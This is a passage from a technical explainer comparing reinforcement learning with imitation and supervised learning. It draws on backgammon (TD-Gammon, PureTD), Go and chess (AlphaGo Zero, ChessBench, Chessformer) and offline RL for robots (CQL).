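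The self-play network played well even though its estimates were often wrong by about 10 percentage points, while good and bad moves commonly differed by 1 point or less. Tesauro illustrates this with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the better move, while one that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 picks the worse move despite being much more accurate. The positions a player can reach in one move are similar, so the network's errors on them tend to be similar too, and much of the error cancels when it compares them.

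### TD-Gammon against top players

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the self-play network. It soon reached 71% against Gammontool, and further development turned it into TD-Gammon, which far surpassed Neurogammon. Its exhibition games against leading players ended as follows:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net loss in points | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
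| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

These samples are small for a game with dice. Players can double the stakes during a game, so one gammon at doubled stakes is worth 4 points, more than half of the second version's loss. The later versions had trained for longer but also searched a little way ahead, so self-play doesn't account for all of the improvement. But the experts' analysis supports the trend. Robertie thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against any human in a long session. Kit Woolsey, another top player, studied dozens of its games and rated its judgement of positions well above his own, although he found its technique weaker in some simple positions where a human can calculate the best play.

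### Mistakes in the expert labels

For about 30 years, nearly all experts played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by moving a single checker to a valuable point and hoping that the opponent wouldn't hit it. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost checkers. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis of the choice using rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. The analysis found that the old move was worse. A few top players won tournaments with the new move, and by 1995 almost everyone had switched to it.

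A classifier trained on games from before the change would have learned the inferior move, just as the classifier in the take-or-invest example learned to take the smaller reward. Tesauro's second case is from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made a move that three expert commentators approved. In TD-Gammon's rollouts, an alternative that hardly any human would have considered was better by nearly a tenth of a point.

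These rollouts used TD-Gammon both to play the games and to judge the moves, so its weaknesses could have biased the results. The tournament results are more independent evidence for the opening move. Tesauro also notes that rollouts had proved reliable for most ordinary positions even when played by a program of only intermediate strength.

### Dice, self-play and the learning algorithm

Backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play. The dice take the players into many different positions, so the learner explores without making random moves of its own. Checkers go backwards only when hit, so even a random player finishes the game after hundreds or thousands of moves and receives a reward. The chance of winning also changes fairly smoothly as the checkers move, which makes it easier for a network to learn. Within a few thousand games, Tesauro's networks had learned simple rules, such as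 avoiding lone checkers, that were enough to beat typical human beginners.

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver found in *TDLeaf(λ)* that self-play worked much less well in chess, which has no dice. Their program, KnightCap, used temporal-difference learning to adjust how it scored positions. One copy learned from 308 games against varied opponents on the internet, and another from 600 games against itself. The self-play copy lost a 100-game match to the other by 11 points to 89. A program that always chooses the same move in the same position tends to repeat similar games, and KnightCap's self-play games were also unlike those of human players at its level. Researchers who applied self-play to Othello and Go found it important to add randomness.

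Pollack and Blair argued in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998) that temporal-difference learning was not the main reason for Tesauro's success. They trained a similar network with hill-climbing, one of the simplest methods. The current champion network played a few games against a copy of itself whose weights had been changed slightly at random. Each pair of games used the same dice rolls, with the order of play reversed in the second game. If the copy won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. In later rounds, the copy had to win a larger share of the games.

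After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players that Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%. They thought this roughly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks, but when Tesauro later first tested those networks against Pubeval, they were substantially stronger. In his reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he suggested that hill-climbing had found only a linear approximation to good play, in which each feature of the board has the same weight regardless of the other features.

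Hill-climbing doesn't assign credit to individual moves, but it keeps changes that win whole games of self-play. Pollack and Blair's experiment therefore removed temporal differences while keeping the long-term objective and the self-generated data. These two were enough to produce a respectable player, though Tesauro's reply indicates that better credit assignment added a good deal of playing strength.

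They also trained a modified version of the algorithm against fixed opponents to test how much self-play contributed. The network learned quickly from a weak opponent at first, then slowed because it was already winning most games. It learned little from a strong opponent at the start because it nearly always lost. The same algorithm did better when the network played itself, because its opponent was always about as good as it was.

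Backgammon itself helps keep games close. Pollack and Blair played out many positions 200 times each and found that a player's chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85% while hits were still possible. Most moves therefore had a real chance of affecting the result. In a task where one early mistake makes success impossible, most attempts would not help the learner tell good later moves from bad ones.

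### Self-play and copied evaluations in 2026

Several strong backgammon programs appeared in 2026, and three of them have documented training methods: Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) reports that the developers of all three tried self-play first, but it stalled well below the strength the programs later reached. The developers then trained their networks on targets computed by GNU Backgammon, an established open-source program.

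Strehl's own program, PureTD, learns only from self-play. Its inputs describe the board without expert features, and its network has about 560,000 parameters in four hidden layers. It chooses a move by scoring the position that each possible move would produce, without searching further ahead. One version plays without the doubling cube, the device players use to raise the stakes, and another learned both how to move and when to double. The table gives PureTD's average gain per game in thousandths of a point, from matches of 2 million to 10 million games.

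| Opponent | Opponent's search | Without doubling | With doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon | None | +45.8 | +85.2 |
| GNU Backgammon | One turn ahead | +12.1 | +27.2 |
| GNU Backgammon | Two turns ahead | – | −20.7 |
| Open Sage | None | +36.8 | +79.5 |
| Open Sage | One turn ahead | +5.9 | +23.8 |

GNU Backgammon beats PureTD when it looks two turns ahead, but it then takes at least 75 times as long as PureTD to choose a move. Strehl calls PureTD's strength near the state of the art, and an analysis of its games by eXtreme Gammon, one of the strongest programs, supports this. The analysis estimates that PureTD loses an average of 0.0016 points per decision. Players generally regard an average loss below about 0.004 as superhuman.

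PureTD's method is close to TD-Gammon's with λ = 0, but its main improvement is an idea Tesauro proposed in 1992. Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves an estimate towards the one that follows a single roll, so luck affects every target. Later in training, PureTD finds the best move for each of the 21 possible rolls and averages the resulting estimates, weighted by each roll's probability. This is the Bellman equation with no discounting and no reward before the end.

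Strehl compared targets averaged over dice rolls with targets from single rolls, starting training in both cases from the same partly trained network, which was 0.028 points per game behind the finished version. The network trained on averaged targets caught up after 65 million games. The best of several settings for single rolls was still 0.026 points behind after 358 million. A smaller network, with one hidden layer, lost to the four-layer network by 0.083 points per game, although Strehl may not have trained it for long enough.

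Noisy targets, small networks or stopping too early could each explain why self-play stalled for other developers. Strehl's finished networks also seemed to have stopped improving, but 500 million more games made them stronger by 3 to 7 thousandths of a point. He didn't retrain the other programs with his method, so why they stalled remains uncertain.

Copying a strong program can work just as well. Raccoon's network learned from GNU Backgammon's evaluations two turns ahead, and its developer reports that it beats GNU Backgammon without search by about 0.047 points per game, almost the same margin as PureTD's. That figure comes from only 18,000 games, and the network is much slower than GNU Backgammon's. Still, the result shows that a network can learn to reproduce search results in a single pass, as researchers have also found in chess.

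### When a label is an estimated return

Open Sage and GNU Backgammon both began with self-play. Their developers then selected a set of positions, had an existing program play each one out many times, and trained the network to predict the average results. Developers often call this second phase supervised learning because the network fits fixed labels. Strehl argues that it is also reinforcement learning. An averaged rollout estimates the value of a position when the existing program plays both sides. It is the λ = 1 target from earlier, with most of the luck averaged out.

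Suppose an existing program always chooses move A in some position. In 10,000 rollouts played by that program after each move, it wins 52% of the time after A and 54% after another move, B. The difference is about three times what chance would typically produce. With only one game after each move, A would come out ahead almost as often as B. A classifier trained to copy the program's choices learns to play A, but a network trained on the rollout averages learns that B is worth more and plays it.

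Rollout labels can make a student better than the program that computed them. But each label is an average over games the old program played from that position, so it includes the effects of all that program's later mistakes. If the student plays the later positions better, the labels become out of date, and further improvement requires new rollouts played by the student.

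## Go and chess: predicting good moves and winning games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Neither game has dice to push the players into varied positions. Temporal-difference learning from self-play, the method behind TD-Gammon, had produced only Go programs that played at a weak amateur level.

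DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo's designers trained networks both to predict human moves and to win games, then measured how useful each kind of training was.

### From copying moves to winning games

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) started with behavioural cloning. They trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the player's move. It predicted the human move in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

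They then copied the network and continued training the copy with the policy gradient. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it would not learn to beat only its latest version. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. A win also rewards the winner's mistakes, but over many games good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones.

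The refined policy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move, while the policy ran none. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. The refined policy had the same structure as the original and started from its weights, so the improvement came from training on game results.

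Accuracy was still a useful guide to playing strength among networks that had all learned from human moves. When Silver and colleagues tried these networks in different sizes inside AlphaGo, small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger. Accuracy became misleading when they compared networks trained for different objectives.

### A stronger player that guided the search less well

AlphaGo chose its moves using Monte Carlo tree search, rather than directly playing the move its policy rated highest. This planning method builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising branches. The policy was used to select which moves to examine. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from the positions the search reached, and the program combined this estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.

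The refined policy played much better on its own, but AlphaGo played better when the original cloned policy suggested the moves. Silver and colleagues think this is because human players choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. If the right move is the policy's third choice, a search will soon try it at a probability of 10%, but may run out of time before trying it at 0.01%.

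For judging positions, however, a value network trained on games between copies of the refined policy worked better than one based on the cloned policy. The best version of AlphaGo therefore used the policy trained on human games to suggest moves and the value network trained on self-play to evaluate positions.

Self-play also reduced overfitting in the value network. When trained on human games, the network memorised their results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result, so there are far fewer independent labels than positions. Silver and colleagues had the refined policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. A network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing.

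### AlphaGo Zero: labels made by search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It has one network with two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, and training repeats the following loop:

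1. In each position, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network. The search assigns each move a probability π according to how often it tried that move.
2. The program chooses a move from these probabilities, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The result, z, is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
3. The network trains on positions from recent games to match π and predict z.
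4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

The training loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the search's probabilities as the label. The last term discourages large weights. The network therefore learns by supervised training on labels that the search computed for positions from the program's own games.

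Each simulation in the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through it. The constant k controls exploration. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds that evaluation to the average for every move on the path.

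Suppose there are two legal moves. The network gives A, which captures some stones, a probability of 0.8, and gives B, a quiet defensive move, 0.2. The position right after A looks good, at +0.4, but the opponent has a strong reply that lowers it to −0.6. The position after B is worth +0.1 at first sight and +0.2 further on. With k = 1, the first ten simulations go as follows:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | New evaluation |
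|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.283 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | A | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | B | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | B | +0.2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.29 | B | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.28 | B | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | A | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | B | +0.2 |

The scores are tied at the start, so the search begins with A, which the network ranked higher. By the end, it has tried A four times, with an average of −0.35, and B six times, with an average of +0.18. The search probabilities are therefore 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which reverses the network's ranking. B's share would keep growing with more simulations.

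Training on this position moves the network's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 towards 0.4 and 0.6. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with a higher probability for B and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

The loop also needs exploration, so the program adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of each search and chooses each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited that move. The program uses the rules of Go as a perfect model of the environment, so it can examine thousands of continuations without playing them.

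### The same network trained on human games

To compare the two sources of labels, Silver and colleagues trained another network with the same architecture on the KGS games. After three days, it predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of self-play. But AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player, and within 24 hours of training it had overtaken the player trained on human games.

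Where AlphaGo Zero failed to predict a professional's move, its own choice may sometimes have been better. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them.

The experiment changed several things at once. The human-trained network learned from a fixed set of mostly amateur games, and its label for each position was the one move played. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in three days, and its labels gave the share of the search spent on each move. The result shows that AlphaGo Zero's full training loop beats copying these human games, but not how much of the gain came from better labels, more data or more relevant positions.

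In another experiment from the same work, Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. A single network for both moves and values predicted professional moves slightly less well than two separate networks, but it made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The combined network judged positions more accurately and ran faster, and a test of move prediction measures neither of these benefits.

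A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The following ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Player | Training | Search in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games and self-play | Yes | 3,739 |
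| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Human games and self-play | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play only | No | 3,055 |

The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, came within 90 points of the program that had beaten the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). A single pass through the network could supply much of what the searches had found during training. Search during play still added 2,130 points, because it can check the particular stones on the board, while the network gives only a general judgement.

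AlphaGo Master used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by training on human games and kept some hand-designed features. It lost a 100-game match to AlphaGo Zero by 11 to 89. Human examples sped up early learning but gave no advantage by the end.

This kind of training now takes much less compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that learned in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight GPUs, starting from random weights and using self-play with search.

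### Grandmaster-level ratings from supervised learning

The strongest evidence that a classifier can compete comes from chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, but not the moves the players chose. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which would have taken one computer about 24 years. The resulting public dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action values, each an estimated chance of winning after a particular move.

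They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal intervals and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict which interval each value belonged to. The largest model had 270 million parameters. It scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without examining the opponent's replies. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is in the range of grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

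This classifier never played a game in training. It needed no exploration or credit assignment because its labels, like the rollout averages in backgammon, already contained the result of looking ahead. Suppose a queen can capture a pawn, but the opponent can trap the queen four moves later. Stockfish finds the trap and gives the capture a value of, say, 10%. The network is trained on the position, the move and that value, and has to learn which features of a position predict such outcomes. This is called distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the output of a slower one, in this case a planner.

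A network can't have memorised enough positions to play this way, because nearly every game soon reaches a new position. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in a test set of 10,000 chess puzzles appeared in the training data, yet the largest model found every move of the solution in 95.4% of the puzzles.

The rating of 2,895 needs some caution, because the same model was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings among people and among programs are hard to compare, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because the evidence comes mainly from fast online games. The only other evidence they know of is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level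 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a different network won all five games against a person rated above 2,100.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among programs, which gives a better idea of what search adds. It included AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method. Both have a policy output and a value output, and both can play without search.

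| Program | Policy output only | Values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ChessBench transformer | – | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

The ChessBench model beat AlphaZero's networks when neither side searched, but it was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data. Leela's value network was stronger than the ChessBench model even without search. The table shows that search made both self-play programs much stronger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the programs differ in their inputs, architectures and amount of training data.

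The labels also caused an unusual weakness, because every position with a forced win received a value of 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or five. The model can't remember its earlier moves, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, and the game could end in a draw. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would have given the two wins different labels, 97% and 95%. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose the move when the model's top five options all looked certain to win, so a few of the moves in its games were chosen by search.

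### Learning the best move or the value of every move

Ruoss and colleagues also tested behavioural cloning of Stockfish. They trained a small model, with 9 million parameters, to predict only Stockfish's best move. Two other models of the same size learned values instead, one for moves and the other for positions. The position-value model scored the position after each legal move and chose the move that left the opponent worst off. Ratings in the table are relative to the cloned model in the same column.

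| Training target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many labels for move values as for best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues limited all three models to 40 million labels, the model that learned move values was no longer stronger than the one that learned position values. Both were still about 250 Elo points ahead of the cloning model, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 80% of the available points.

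When they trained on the same games, the position-value model found Stockfish's best move only 1.8 percentage points more often than the cloned model, but it was 257 rating points stronger. As in backgammon, agreement with the expert counts a harmless alternative and a blunder as equally wrong. If three moves have winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%, a model that learns these values may confuse the first two, which barely lowers its chance of winning, but the large difference in value steers it away from the third.

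Ruoss and colleagues likewise think that cloning performs worse because it trains only on the expert's actions rather than the full range of moves. The value models may also be stronger partly because they use more computation, running the network once for each legal move while the cloned model runs it only once.

Cloning is the better choice when the aim is to play like a person. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one architecture both to imitate people and to play strongly. When trained on human games, with the players' ratings as an input, it predicted 57.1% of their moves, a record for chess. Such a model can reproduce a beginner's natural mistakes, which is useful for teaching. The same design, trained on the search probabilities from Leela's self-play, made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

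### Beyond imitating search

Leela's Chessformer network learned to imitate a search, but it can also play without one by choosing the move with the highest probability. Miłosz and colleagues point out two problems with this. The search's visit counts partly reflect exploration, so they are a noisy guide to the best move when the network plays without search. The training positions also came from games played with search, and without it the network makes different mistakes and reaches different positions, as a cloned driver does.

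They therefore gave the network further training by reinforcement learning, with no search at any stage. It played 1,024 games at a time against itself and made 2,000 updates. After each move, the program calculated

advantage = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the expected score of the player to move, counting a draw as half a point. If a player expects 0.55 before moving and the opponent then expects 0.40, the move has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05, and the policy gradient makes it more likely. This is temporal-difference learning applied to the choice of moves.

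To keep the policy exploring, Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty that becomes very large if the new policy nearly stops playing a move that had a high probability under the original network. They compared it with a reversed version, which mainly penalises moves that had a low probability under the original network, and with the usual entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all legal moves.

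They measured variety by counting how many four-move openings (two moves by each side) were needed to cover 95% of a policy's play. The count was about 22,000 for the original network and about 1,400 for the network trained with the new penalty. A network trained without any penalty or bonus played a single opening 99.9% of the time. The AlphaGo researchers had suspected a similar loss of variety when their refined policy guided the search poorly.

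The table shows the results of the main variants. In training, all of them chose moves less randomly once a game was nearly decided. Each also played 1,000 games against the original network.

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Change in Elo rating | Wins–draws–losses against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 93.85% | – | – |
| Self-play, no penalty or bonus | 94.06% | +9.8 | 326–351–323 |
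| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.90% | −5.8 | 331–323–346 |
| Self-play, reversed penalty | 94.83% | +16.2 | 388–314–298 |
| Self-play, new penalty | 94.87% | +11.7 | 385–267–348 |
| Supervised training on puzzles | 96.80% | −258.0 | 169–101–730 |

With the new penalty, the network also solved 81% of puzzles that required a forced checkmate in four moves, up from 77%. Its largest rating gain was 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, in a variant that kept the randomness of its moves constant. That was the best of many settings, each trained only once, so some of the gain is probably luck, and the improvement in playing strength is less clear than the improvement in puzzles.

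The network trained on puzzle solutions had by far the best puzzle score but was the weakest at playing whole games. Miłosz and colleagues removed the test puzzles from its training set, so it had improved at solving puzzles it had never seen. They attribute its failure in whole games to learning from a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from its own play. The comparison doesn't show that supervised training itself was at fault, because it did not include a network trained, as in DAgger, on search labels for positions from its own play.

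Self-play mainly corrected near misses. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions. Further training with the new penalty fixed about 41% of the errors where the network had given the correct move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability had been below 5%. The policy tried these unlikely moves too rarely for 2,000 updates to correct the errors. Tree search can reach such moves because its bonus for an untried move keeps growing as the search continues.

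## Robot arms, mazes and Atari: learning from recorded behaviour

Self-play requires a game or simulator in which mistakes do little harm. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that attempts with a real robot use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise the robot or reset the scene. A failed attempt may also damage something. Engineers therefore often want to learn as much as they can from a fixed log of past behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on such a log without making new trials. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

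Behavioural cloning can learn from the same log and ignore the rewards. Neither method can then practise in the states its own actions lead to, and such practice was a large advantage in driving and chess. Any advantage that reinforcement learning still has must come from its use of the rewards.

### Joining parts of different recordings

Suppose a log contains two recordings of a robot moving between rooms. In the first, the robot goes from room A to room B, turns left and reaches a dead end with no reward. In the second, it goes from room C to room B, turns right and reaches a goal with a reward of 1.

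In one recording the agent turns left at B, and in the other it turns right, so a cloned policy turns each way with probability 0.5 and reaches the goal from A half the time. Q-learning instead applies the Bellman equation to each entry in the log.

Turning left at B gets a value of 0 and turning right gets 1. With g = 0.9, moving from A to B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the equation uses the best action at B rather than the one taken in that recording. Through what researchers call stitching, the learned policy goes from A to B and then turns right, a route that no recording contains.

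Stitching works only if the recordings really pass through the same state. If the robot from C had the key to the right-hand door, and the state leaves out the key, Q-learning will join its route through that door to the route of a robot that has no key.

### Why conservative Q-learning avoids rare actions

The maximum in the Bellman equation covers every possible action, including those that nobody tried. Suppose the robot could also climb out of a window at B. This earns no reward, but the network has no data on it and estimates its value at 1.5. The value of moving from A to B then rises to 1.35, and the policy sends the robot to the window. An online learner would try the window, get no reward and lower its estimate. In offline learning the wrong estimate stays, and each update spreads it to earlier states. With many untried actions, the maximum tends to pick the one whose value the network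 overestimates most.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method, known as CQL, that counters this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ½ · E( (Q(s, a) − y)² ) + α · ( E over μ of Q(s, a) − E over the log of Q(s, a) )

Here y is the target that the Bellman equation gives. The distribution μ selects actions to penalise, usually those with high current estimates, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each update has three effects:

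1. It moves the estimates for logged actions towards their targets.
2. It lowers the estimates for the actions that μ selects, whether or not they are in the log.
3. It raises the estimates for logged actions, which offsets some or all of the second effect.

Only the second effect applies to the window, so its estimate keeps falling as long as μ selects it. The first effect holds the estimates of logged actions in place, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, compares to an anchor. If every action has its own adjustable value, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows where an estimate settles:

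Q(s, a) = y − α · ( μ(a) / β(a) − 1 )

β(a) is the action's share of the log in that state. Suppose a robot has two ways to open a drawer, μ selects each half the time, and α is 0.1:

| Action | Share of the log | Target | Estimate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull slowly | 95% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Pull hard | 5% | 0.60 | −0.30 |

CQL chooses to pull slowly, even though pulling hard has the higher target. If the log contained both actions equally often, the penalty would cancel out and CQL would pull hard. The penalty makes the average estimate under μ too low, but it can make the estimate for a common action slightly too high, as it does for pulling slowly.

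In this formula, the penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not the number of examples. If the log had a million entries for this state, 50,000 would show the robot pulling hard, but the penalty would be the same unless the engineers reduced α. This can make CQL too cautious. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random actions in two simulated locomotion tasks, and CQL did worse as the random share grew. Random data reduce the share of the expert's actions, which increases the penalty on them.

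### When values help more than an expert's example

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods when the log comes from an expert, which favours cloning. The analysis assumes that an episode's total reward is at most 1, as when a robot either succeeds or fails. H is the horizon, equal to 1/(1 − g), S is the number of states and N is the number of entries in the log.

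C measures how well the log covers the best policy. For each action in each state, divide how often the best policy uses it by how often it appears in the log. C is the largest of these ratios, and it equals 1 if the log comes from the best policy itself. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

cloning: (C − 1) · H/2 + S·H/N

conservative value learning: √(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N

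The first term for cloning is the cost of copying a demonstrator who differs from the best policy, and it stays the same however long the log is. Both terms for value learning shrink as the log grows. With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 and 10 million entries, S·H/N is 0.01:

| C | Limit on cloning's loss | Limit on value learning's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

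These are upper limits, so the actual losses could be much smaller. For C = 1, Kumar and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about S·H/N without further assumptions. Cloning already matches that limit, so value learning cannot offer a better guarantee when the expert is perfect and the log matches the task exactly.

A change in starting positions can raise C above 1 even if the expert never makes a mistake. A robot that starts in a corner where the expert rarely started will need actions that are rare in the log.

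Value learning also has an advantage when few states are critical. In a non-critical state, many actions have values within a small amount ε/H of the best, and the rest are clearly worse. A robot crossing a wide room can take many directions, but only one or two will do in a narrow doorway, and every state on a cliff edge is critical. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways but must close its gripper carefully.

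Suppose an expert in a wide room takes each of ten good directions 8% of the time and makes the same bad turn the other 20%. A clone that always picks the most common action makes the bad turn every time, and a clone that samples from the expert's probabilities makes it 20% of the time. A value learner only needs enough data to estimate that the bad turn leads to lower rewards. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as cloning when critical states make up about 1/H of the steps. The proof assumes that states appear in the log as often as the best policy visits them, and that the log contains every action several times in each state.

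### Learning from failed attempts

Value learning can also benefit from mistakes in the log. A log of perfect drives through a doorway shows where to steer, but not what happens when the robot steers too far left. Failed attempts supply this information, and the value learner learns what to avoid from their low rewards, whereas a policy cloned from the same log would copy the failures.

The mistakes have to occur in useful places. Kumar and colleagues require every action that the best policy uses in at least a fraction b/H of its steps to make up at least a fraction b of the log. Rare but necessary actions must therefore be much more common in the log than in the best policy's own behaviour. With such data, they bound the loss of value learning by

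√(H/(b·N)) + H/(b·N) + √b + C·S/N

again leaving out constants and logarithms. If the log is large and b is fixed, the main term that depends on the horizon is the first one, which grows with √H. Cloning's bound on expert data grows with H. A task four times as long therefore doubles one and quadruples the other.

This comparison covers only how the bounds grow with the horizon, H. For a fixed horizon, cloning's bound shrinks faster as the amount of expert data, N, increases, in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N. Kumar and colleagues reach an overall bound of about √H by choosing b close to √H/N, but no policy can lose more than 1 in their setting, so a bound of √H guarantees nothing for a particular task. Their experiments are better evidence that noisy data help.

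One practical way to get such data is to clone a policy from the demonstrations, record its attempts, including the failures, and train the value learner on both the recordings and the demonstrations. DAgger also uses a policy's own attempts but needs an expert to label them, whereas this method uses rewards instead.

### Results with robot arms, hands and mazes

The experiments used CQL as the value learner. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. In the two harder versions, it first had to close another drawer or move an object out of the way. The arm received a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing otherwise.

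A program supplied 5,000 recordings for each task. Kumar and colleagues kept only successful attempts in the expert log. For the noisy log, they added noise to the program's movements and kept failed attempts too, so only 40% to 50% of attempts to open or close a drawer succeeded.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL untuned, expert log | CQL tuned, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
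| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move object, open drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

In the last task, cloning the expert succeeded in 14.5% of attempts, and CQL trained on noisy data succeeded in 85.7%. Of the 71 percentage points between them, only 9 came from switching to tuned CQL on the expert data. The other 62 came from switching to the noisy data. The figures don't show how much another method, such as cloning only the successful attempts, could have gained from the noisy data.

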